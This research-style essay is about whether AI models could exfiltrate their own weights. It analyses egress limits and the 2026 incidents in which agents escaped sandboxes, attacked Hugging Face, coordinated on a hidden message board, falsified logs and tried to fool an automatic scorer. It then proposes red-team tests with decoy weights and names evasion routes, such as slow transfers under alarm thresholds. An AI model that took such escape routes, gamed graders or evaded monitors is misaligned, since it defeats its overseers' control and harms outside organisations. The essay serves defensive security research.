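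The method detects responses that the model would not normally have produced, so it catches a thief who tampers with the inference server. But the researchers say that it doesn't defend against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. If a misaligned model could read its weights and chose to write them into its responses, the responses would pass the check as genuine. An egress limit would still slow the transfer.

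### Measuring the escape route

Penetration testers can measure this step much more efficiently than most others. If they send harmless data through a connection for an hour, they can calculate how long two terabytes would take without waiting 18 days or repeating the test 59 times. They can also measure how much data gets out before someone stops them:

data lost = rate × (time until the alarm + time from alarm to cut-off).

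The Next Web describes an incident in which these two times were very different. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had used an API key to run models, including Mythos Preview, for unauthorised work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, but a transfer at 10 megabits per second would have moved less than 7 gigabytes in 90 minutes and about 2.3 terabytes in three weeks. A large transfer should be easier to notice than a misused key, and a test with decoy weights could measure how much easier.

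A developer can use the same formula to work out how low its cap needs to be. If detection and cut-off together take a day, a limit of 185 megabits per second is just low enough to stop a thief from finishing a two-terabyte transfer. If the thief would accept a copy a tenth of the size, the limit has to be 18.5 megabits per second. Testers can measure the delay but not how poor a copy a thief would accept, so the developer has to choose which copy size to plan for and justify that choice.

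They also need to check whether the cap covers every route. One forgotten connection at 1 gigabit per second would reduce the time to 4.4 hours, however slow the others were. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists developers' machines and backup systems among the routes its method doesn't cover. Staff may also have good reasons to download large volumes of model output or server logs. Testers can accurately measure the routes they know about, but failing to find an uncapped one doesn't show that none exists. A model that knew the network better might find a route they had missed.

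### Copies that are supposed to move

Developers also have legitimate reasons to move their weights. Anthropic runs its main models on three other companies' clouds, and under a cap of 10 megabits per second, a new two-terabyte model would take 18.5 days to reach each one. Such a developer needs either a faster route or a way to lift the cap temporarily, and the cap then protects the weights only as well as the process for approving these exceptions does. Regular large transfers also make a theft harder to distinguish from a legitimate transfer.

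Thiergart and colleagues would avoid this problem by keeping each weight enclave in a single building and sending anything above the cap on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training a model across several sites infeasible. A model acting alone couldn't carry the drives, but it might persuade or deceive an employee into approving a shipment. Testers could check this by requesting a transfer of harmless data through the normal approval process.

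## What have models done when they met real network barriers?

In 2026 several models got out of their closed test environments. They reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computers, but nobody has reported that any of them took weights. These incidents are the closest thing to outcome data on self-exfiltration, although they concern a related step.

Only OpenAI's agents broke through a network barrier. Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, and the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model it was testing access to the internet.

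### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents' code ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software only through an internal package server, which was directly connected to the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also didn't monitor the models' written reasoning during these evaluations, though it did monitor the network.

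Agents began to misuse the package server in May, during training. They left notes on it for one another, and by 26 May they had made it fetch material from the internet. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. When it failed under the load on 4 July, OpenAI's responders discovered the intrusion, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server. The new server came online early on 6 July, and agents were on the internet again about 47 hours later.

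METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, covers this second escape. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, which made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises discussed on the board.

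OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR found that, within hours of meeting, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. Neither account describes the agents looking for weights.

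Between 11 and 13 July, agents used login credentials that people had accidentally made public, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of its servers. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. A small human team could hardly try so many things in a weekend, although human testers can move as fast. Two of them took full control of an American weapon system in a day.

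Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network. This attack is more relevant to weight theft. On 19 July they used a publicly known flaw in the operating system to take over the machine beneath their sandbox. The same day, agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package server. Before OpenAI stopped them, agents had administrator access to a research cluster and login tokens associated with the services that manage the company's secrets and cloud permissions.

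OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not say whether agents reached any weights. OpenAI says it quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the activity and is tightening access to weights. METR's review did not cover the attack on OpenAI's network, so outsiders don't know the fact that matters most here, whether those login tokens would have given access to stored weights.

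According to Transformer, in another escape at OpenAI that year, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the model. OpenAI apparently did not disclose the incident for at least ten weeks. Transformer describes copying weights to an outside server as a possible next step. The incident shows that the model could get past the barrier, but the test results were presumably a very small file, so it does not show that the model could move a large one.

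### Alarms without a response

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders of the later response did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
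| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package server | Staff rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and linked them to the attack the next day |

The second warning was the clearest missed chance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders correctly traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Penetration testers in other sectors have often found that the alarm worked but the response to it failed.

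Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers before OpenAI did. It used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the pattern among them revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not know who was responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

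A developer might get no such help if a model stole its own weights, because no outside victim would raise the alarm if the model copied itself to a server it had rented. The agents had been back on the internet for 11 days when the alert of 19 July came. In that time, even a connection limited to 10 megabits per second can carry about 1.2 terabytes.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so this is weak evidence that it would catch new kinds. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

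The agents also tried to tamper with the record of their actions. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had falsified small passages to make one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they meant to mislead human reviewers, which a model stealing weights would have more reason to do.

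### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and the company later found a fourth. All of them happened in exercises built by an outside firm, in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The filters against hacking were off, as they were at OpenAI.

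| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the January incident in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | The model recognised that the company was real and carried on |
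| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The package registry removed the package after about an hour |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic says that in the first three incidents it disclosed, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. It also says that none exfiltrated itself or deliberately tried to escape, and that the evaluation machines had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. These runs are therefore poor evidence about whether a model could beat a well-defended network, and they did not test any defences around the weights.

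The incidents provide evidence about detection. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic found the first three incidents within about a day of starting to look.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second pass, by Claude, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The wider search is reassuring about similar attacks on outsiders but less so about weight theft, because the first pass looked for signs of internet access and could easily have missed an agent that probed Anthropic's internal network without leaving it.

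In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models treated the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had originally stopped by itself, continued the attack in most replays, so a developer can't count on a model to stop when it discovers that a barrier is missing.

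### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, again without the usual safeguards against hacking. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and says that no harm resulted.

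The model targeted a piece of public software and its maintainer, not weights. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attack did not fall. This is evidence of what the model was willing to do, but not of whether it could get past a network barrier, because the test had none.

### Sandboxes that are easy to leave

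Anthropic has since measured how often its models misbehave in artificial versions of these situations. The second row of the table comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

| Test | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated copy of a misconfigured exercise: the model took a severely harmful action | About 80% | About 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
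| Deliberately weakened sandbox: the model used credentials or files from outside it | 39% | 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 |

Both tests mainly measure whether a model will cross a boundary when doing so is easy. A low rate of crossing could mean that the model is unwilling to leave, but it doesn't show that a properly built sandbox would contain a model that was trying to get out.

The fall from 39% to about 3% is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between the two newest models, at 3.1% and 3.3%, is not. A researcher would need about 120,000 scenarios for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between those rates. A 3% rate still matters for an agent that works all day. If the scenarios resembled ordinary tasks and were independent of one another, the agent would have a 96% chance of crossing the line at least once in 100 of them.

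The fall may be partly due to models recognising tests. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the exercise does not show whether they would have held back on the real internet.

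### Using models to test the walls

Anthropic has had its models probe its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. After the July incidents, it explicitly told pre-release models to try to escape from its isolation software, so that staff could fix the flaws the models found. It also asks outside evaluators to run a similar test before they evaluate a pre-release model without its usual safeguards. In that test, the model examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If it succeeds, it is supposed to stop and report.

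This kind of test avoids one problem with human testers, because the tester has the same skills as the attacker the developer is worried about. It would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection in minutes. Whether it would have caught OpenAI's flaws depends on how much effort went into the test. The agents that escaped were among thousands, and they had weeks of earlier discoveries from training and far more computing time for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. A few copies of the same model working for an afternoon might well have found nothing. The model would also have to try its best for the test to be informative.

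OpenAI also plans to have its models attack its research environments continuously. Some benefits have already appeared outside the company. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) links to release notes in which the package server's maker credits eight vulnerabilities to OpenAI. The agents had exploited some flaws in the server during the incident, and OpenAI's models found others in the later review.

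### Skill or bad configuration?

OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot and presents it as evidence of what capable agents can now do. The events support this. The agents found and combined several unreported flaws, and they escaped again two days after professionals had rebuilt the server. Over a weekend, they also got through the defences of Hugging Face, a real company operating normally.

A sceptic could blame these events on poor configuration. All the sandboxes depended on one shared server connected to the internet, and before July many agents used the same login for it. At least one machine had a publicly known, unpatched flaw. OpenAI gave agents some exercises that may have been impossible and left its best monitors off. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure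 by a factor of more than 100. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how clearly the prompt stated their limits.

Configuration mistakes almost completely explain how models left the environment in Anthropic's incidents, but they explain only part of what happened in OpenAI's. Better settings would have made the OpenAI escape harder and slower, but staff repaired the faults they knew about and the agents found others. Whether an escape depended on a configuration mistake or on the model's skill also matters less to a developer than it might seem, because large networks always contain some mistakes and much of an intruder's skill lies in finding them.

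Earlier reviews had found few of these problems. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but doesn't say who tested it, for how long, or against what kind of attacker. This is a rare documented case of a breach after defences had apparently passed a test. The test can't have covered the flaws in the package server, which were unknown, though a reviewer might have questioned why so much depended on that server. At Anthropic, a careful check of the exercise machines' internet access would have exposed the mistake. The company already knew that its main monitoring missed most evaluations, but it didn't know about the open connection.

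### Why there is no rate for weight theft

As far as anyone has reported, no model in these incidents tried to take weights, so we can't calculate from them how often such an attempt would succeed.

The rate of escapes depends almost entirely on what you count. Anthropic's first search found one incident in 47,000 runs, while its second found one in 120 million transcripts for nearly the same set of events. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of an incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. In OpenAI's case, some 700 agents took part in the attack, but they shared credentials and methods on a message board, so they should be counted as closer to one success than to 700.

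Leaving a sandbox is also only one step in stealing weights, which would be much harder to send out than the files these agents took. One file from a Hugging Face user's account was 731 megabytes, and two terabytes of weights would be about 2,700 times as large. An egress limit that let the file through could delay the weights for weeks.

The public record contains only what companies chose to disclose. Transformer quotes the view that the Hugging Face incident, perhaps the most striking AI security incident so far, would apparently not have been reportable under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. An escape with no outside victim to publish its own account would be easier to keep private, and nobody outside the companies can say how many such escapes there have been.

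## How should a test be designed to bear on self-exfiltration?

The incidents of 2026 tested only the barriers that the models happened to meet. A developer that wants evidence on whether a model could steal its own weights has to commission a test of that specifically. In a suitable test, skilled people with the best available models would start from the position of an internal agent and try to get decoy weights out of the network while the defenders did their normal work.

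The closest public exercise is Zero Energy, a simulated company network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of the part holding the fictional company's research. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zero Energy had no model weights and no security team, but its successes and mistakes are useful to anyone designing a test of weight security.

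### Where the testers start

The testers should get a copy of an internal agent's account, with the same tools, credentials and network location. If they start outside the network, they may spend the whole test on obstacles that an agent doesn't face. Agents' access varies, so the developer should copy the account with the widest access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies keep an inventory of their internal models and assess what each can reach, which would help them identify that account. A second team could start from an ordinary agent's sandbox to show how much of the risk comes from a few agents with unusual access.

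Testers should also check the model's starting position before a test. AISI had meant the Zero Energy models to start outside the protected network, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the error; otherwise, readers would have credited the models with beating outer defences they could skip. It plans to test outside and inside positions separately.

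### What they try to take

The target should be decoy weights, because nobody can responsibly let testers steal the real ones, and a small marked file would not test whether they could transfer something as large as a model. The decoy needs the same size, encryption, storage and approval rules as real weights, and the defenders should not be able to tell it from them. It should also run on an inference server, since real weights are exposed while a machine is computing with them. An old model whose weights are already public would work if padded to the right size, and losing it would do no harm. The padding should compress about as well as real weights do, or testers who compress the file will get a misleading transfer time.

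The developer should encrypt the decoy and the real weights with different keys, so that a team that unlocks one doesn't get the other. A team that took over the system managing the keys could still unlock both, so the organisers should stop the team at that point and record that it could have read the weights.

### Who attacks, and with what

The testers should be independent of the defenders. People who built a defence tend to check the routes they have already thought of, and they have a reason to prefer a good result. The developer's board or a regulator should therefore choose the testers and receive their report, and the testers' fee should not depend on what they find.

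The team also needs the developer's best internal model, with the filters against hacking switched off. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design of Zero Energy without finding a complete route to the target. GPT-6.2 Astra found one in every run, in as little as 5 hours and 18 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model, found none. The comparison with the NCSC is rough, because the NCSC only reviewed a design while the models attacked a network, and the router error helped them. Still, a developer that relied on expert review or on July's model would have thought this network secure.

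The test still needs human testers, because METR's tester found ways past Anthropic's monitoring that the models of early 2026 mostly missed. To check that a team is good enough, the organisers could plant one flaw of known difficulty in a part of the network that gives no access to the rest. If the team misses that flaw, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

### What to measure

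| Measure | How to record it | What a bare "fail" could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Links completed | Whether the team reached, read and moved the decoy | The team held the unencrypted file when time ran out |
| Effort | Working days, copies of the model, and tokens used | The team gave up after two days |
| Volume moved | Data arriving at an outside server that the organisers control | Most of the file had already left |
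| Time to detection | From the first action that should raise an alarm until someone able to respond sees it | Nobody read the alarm |
| Time to cut-off | From then until the team loses access | Staff saw the alarm and did nothing |

A record of effort should include the models' computing budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the research firm Lyptus Research. With a budget of two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it had the same chance on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. A model's failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that it would fail if it could use a developer's own computing clusters.

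The two times are realistic only if the defenders don't know that a test is under way. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it couldn't measure either time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

A few senior people must know about a live test so that they can stop it if it goes wrong. When the defenders cut off an attacking team, the organisers should note the time, restore the team's access and score its later progress separately. That way the test measures both how fast the defenders respond and how well the remaining barriers hold.

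### Exclusions and predictions

The organisers should list every method the rules forbade, such as attacking a cloud provider's machines or planting code in shared software. For each method, they should estimate the chance that a model would get the weights that way. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the defences or the rules stopped the testers.

The security team, the testers and some outsiders should each write down before the test how far they expect the attack to get. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building the network, and a model solved it on first use. The failed prediction is itself useful evidence, because it shows that specialists with early access to the strongest models had underestimated them.

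A developer should also say in advance which results would change its mind, as Anthropic did for one finding in February 2026.

### An invented exercise

Suppose a developer has two terabytes of weights and limits all traffic out of the protected area to 10 megabits per second. It gives three independent teams an agent's account and many copies of its best model. Each team has five people and six weeks. The security staff predict a 10% chance that any team will read the decoy before the defenders cut it off, and an outside panel predicts 60%. These numbers and the results in the table are invented.

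| Team | Progress before the first cut-off | First cut-off | Progress after access was restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the decoy and began sending it | Day 16 | Found no other way to send it |
| B | Reached the decoy's storage but could not read it | Day 9 | Read the decoy |
| C | Spread through the research network | Day 4 | Reached the decoy's storage |

None of the three teams completed the theft, but three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The results for the individual steps are more informative. All three teams eventually reached the storage and two read the decoy, so the internal barriers delayed the attackers but did not reliably stop them.

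Team A sent data at the full permitted rate for 12 hours. The alarm reached staff after nine hours, and they took another three to cut the connection. By then 54 gigabytes had left, or 2.7% of the file. Sending the whole file would have taken 18.5 days, 37 times as long as the defenders took to stop the transfer. A thief might settle for a compressed copy a tenth of the size, which would take about 44 hours to send, less than four times the response time. The test measured only one response, and a slower one over a holiday weekend could take more than 44 hours.

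The organisers then try a quieter transfer, sending decoy data from another machine at 1 megabit per second for ten days. Nobody notices, and 108 gigabytes leave, more than half of the compressed copy.

The developer can now say that its staff once interrupted a fast transfer in time, but not that they would notice a slow one. It should close the routes that teams A and B used and add an alarm for the total volume sent to unfamiliar addresses over a month. A threshold of 20 gigabytes would have stopped the slow transfer in under two days. The developer should then repeat both transfers.

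The outside panel had thought Team A was six times as likely to succeed as the security staff had. Since Team A did succeed, the developer should give less weight to the staff's estimates for the routes that the rules excluded.

### One result, three attackers

The same findings mean different things for different thieves.

| Invented finding | Outside thief | Human insider | Internal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
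| Two teams reached the decoy's storage before their first cut-off | Matters once the thief has similar access | Someone with similar access and skill could probably do the same | A route existed, if the agent could find it |
| Staff interrupted the fast transfer | Applies to theft over the network | Doesn't apply to carrying out a drive | Applies unless a person helps |
| Nobody noticed the slow transfer | A serious weakness | A serious weakness | A serious weakness |
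| The first cut-off took 4 to 16 days | Could be shorter, since a stranger's login may stand out | Could be longer, since the actions look like normal work | Could be shorter where monitors read the agent's reasoning |

An outside thief must first get in. If the chance of that were 20%, and the thief then matched the three teams' one-in-three rate of reading the weights before being caught, the overall chance of success would be about 7% (0.2 × 1/3). But each team worked for only about seven person-months, while a criminal syndicate at RAND's OC3 level would have 60 and might do considerably better.

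The exercise is more useful as a warning about human insiders than as reassurance. An employee can use the routes that the teams found, and might also carry equipment out of the building or get a colleague to approve a request.

The result for the agent comes closest to meeting the transfer condition. Outside the excluded routes, the 63% limit on a complete theft applies to any agent that is no more capable than the testers' model and has no more copies or time.

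Team A's success doesn't show that the agent could read the weights by itself, because a person may have supplied the decisive idea. The organisers could test whether it could by restoring the original network in an isolated copy and letting the agent try without human help.

### When a result expires

A failed attack can go out of date without any change to the network, because the next model may be better than the testers.

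AISI tracks this progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
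|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |

The February estimate may already be too slow. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than the trend predicted, though AISI couldn't tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and these two models completed almost all of them, so it can no longer measure the best models well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment of four months or less.

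If the testers are ahead of the model by some factor, the lead lasts for

shelf life = doubling time × log₂(lead).

Suppose skilled people make a team equivalent to a model that can handle tasks four times as long. That lead is two doublings, or 9.4 months at AISI's February rate. But nobody has measured the lead for a real team, and the length of isolated tasks is only a rough guide to success against a defended network.

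Models' attack capabilities can also jump from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges at the top difficulty level. A developer that had tested its defences with GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed to test them again as soon as it had GPT-6 Astra.

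Six months is therefore a reasonable maximum life for a failed test, and some events should end it sooner:

- An internal model scores clearly higher on hacking tests than the one the testers used. This includes new checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as new releases. AISI found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved a simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.
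- Agents get wider access, or work with less monitoring.
- The developer adds a data centre or a cloud partner, or raises its egress limit.
- The developer substantially rebuilds its internal network. In 2026, for example, Anthropic began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity and retired some of its shared services.
- Someone finds a serious flaw in software along the path to the weights.

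Results about outside thieves may stay valid a little longer than results about an internal agent, because the agent may already be running the developer's newest model before anyone outside has it. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cites AISI reporting that models with public weights trail the most capable ones by four to six months, and he expects public weights comparable to the Astra models during 2027.

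### Objections

A live test could interrupt a service or open a route to the real weights. The developer can try the most dangerous steps in a copy of its network, but a copy differs from the original in ways that affect security. AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it didn't work well in Zero Energy's virtual machines. The simulated network also had no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a company. Some of the test therefore has to run on the live network.

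The testers' own AI tools are also a danger because they may break the test's rules. Anthropic advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. It also recommends a monitor that is given the limits and ends any run that breaks them.

Anthropic also advises checking that a task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible one often look for ways around it. The organisers of a weight-security test can't follow that advice, since they are trying to find out whether the theft is possible. They can instead tell the agents that reporting failure is acceptable, and have people approve risky actions. Approval slows the agents, so a test that requires it would understate how fast an unsupervised model could act.

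Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer. At an invented rate of $40,000 per person-month, the three invented teams' work of about 21 person-months would cost $840,000. That is about 1% of the $78 million that RAND's report cites for the computing time used to train GPT-4. Models are much cheaper than people. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so a developer could rerun the automated part for every new checkpoint and hire people twice a year. But those prices exclude the cost of building the network, and an automated rerun would miss whatever only people can find. Security staff also have to fix the problems each test finds, and a developer can't quickly hire more of them.

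A test also produces instructions for stealing weights. The developer can store the records where its agents can't read them, keep them out of training data, and publish only the measurements. It also has to remove everything the testers' agents created, since OpenAI's agents regained control of a server with a key that earlier agents had left behind. These precautions reduce but don't eliminate the risk, because the testers will remember what they did and some repairs take months. A developer that expects a flaw to stay open for months has a good reason to delay reporting it, but still has no good reason to avoid looking for it.

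No team can imitate a model more capable than any that exists, and this is the hardest objection to answer. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and it saw the Astra models do original security research that it had not seen from models before. The organisers can partly compensate by giving a team access beyond each barrier in turn. If a future model defeats the first barrier by an unknown method, the developer will still know how well the second held against people who started past the first. This fails if the same method defeats every barrier.

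An egress limit is less vulnerable to this problem, though a more capable model might still find a connection the limit doesn't cover or persuade someone to raise the limit.
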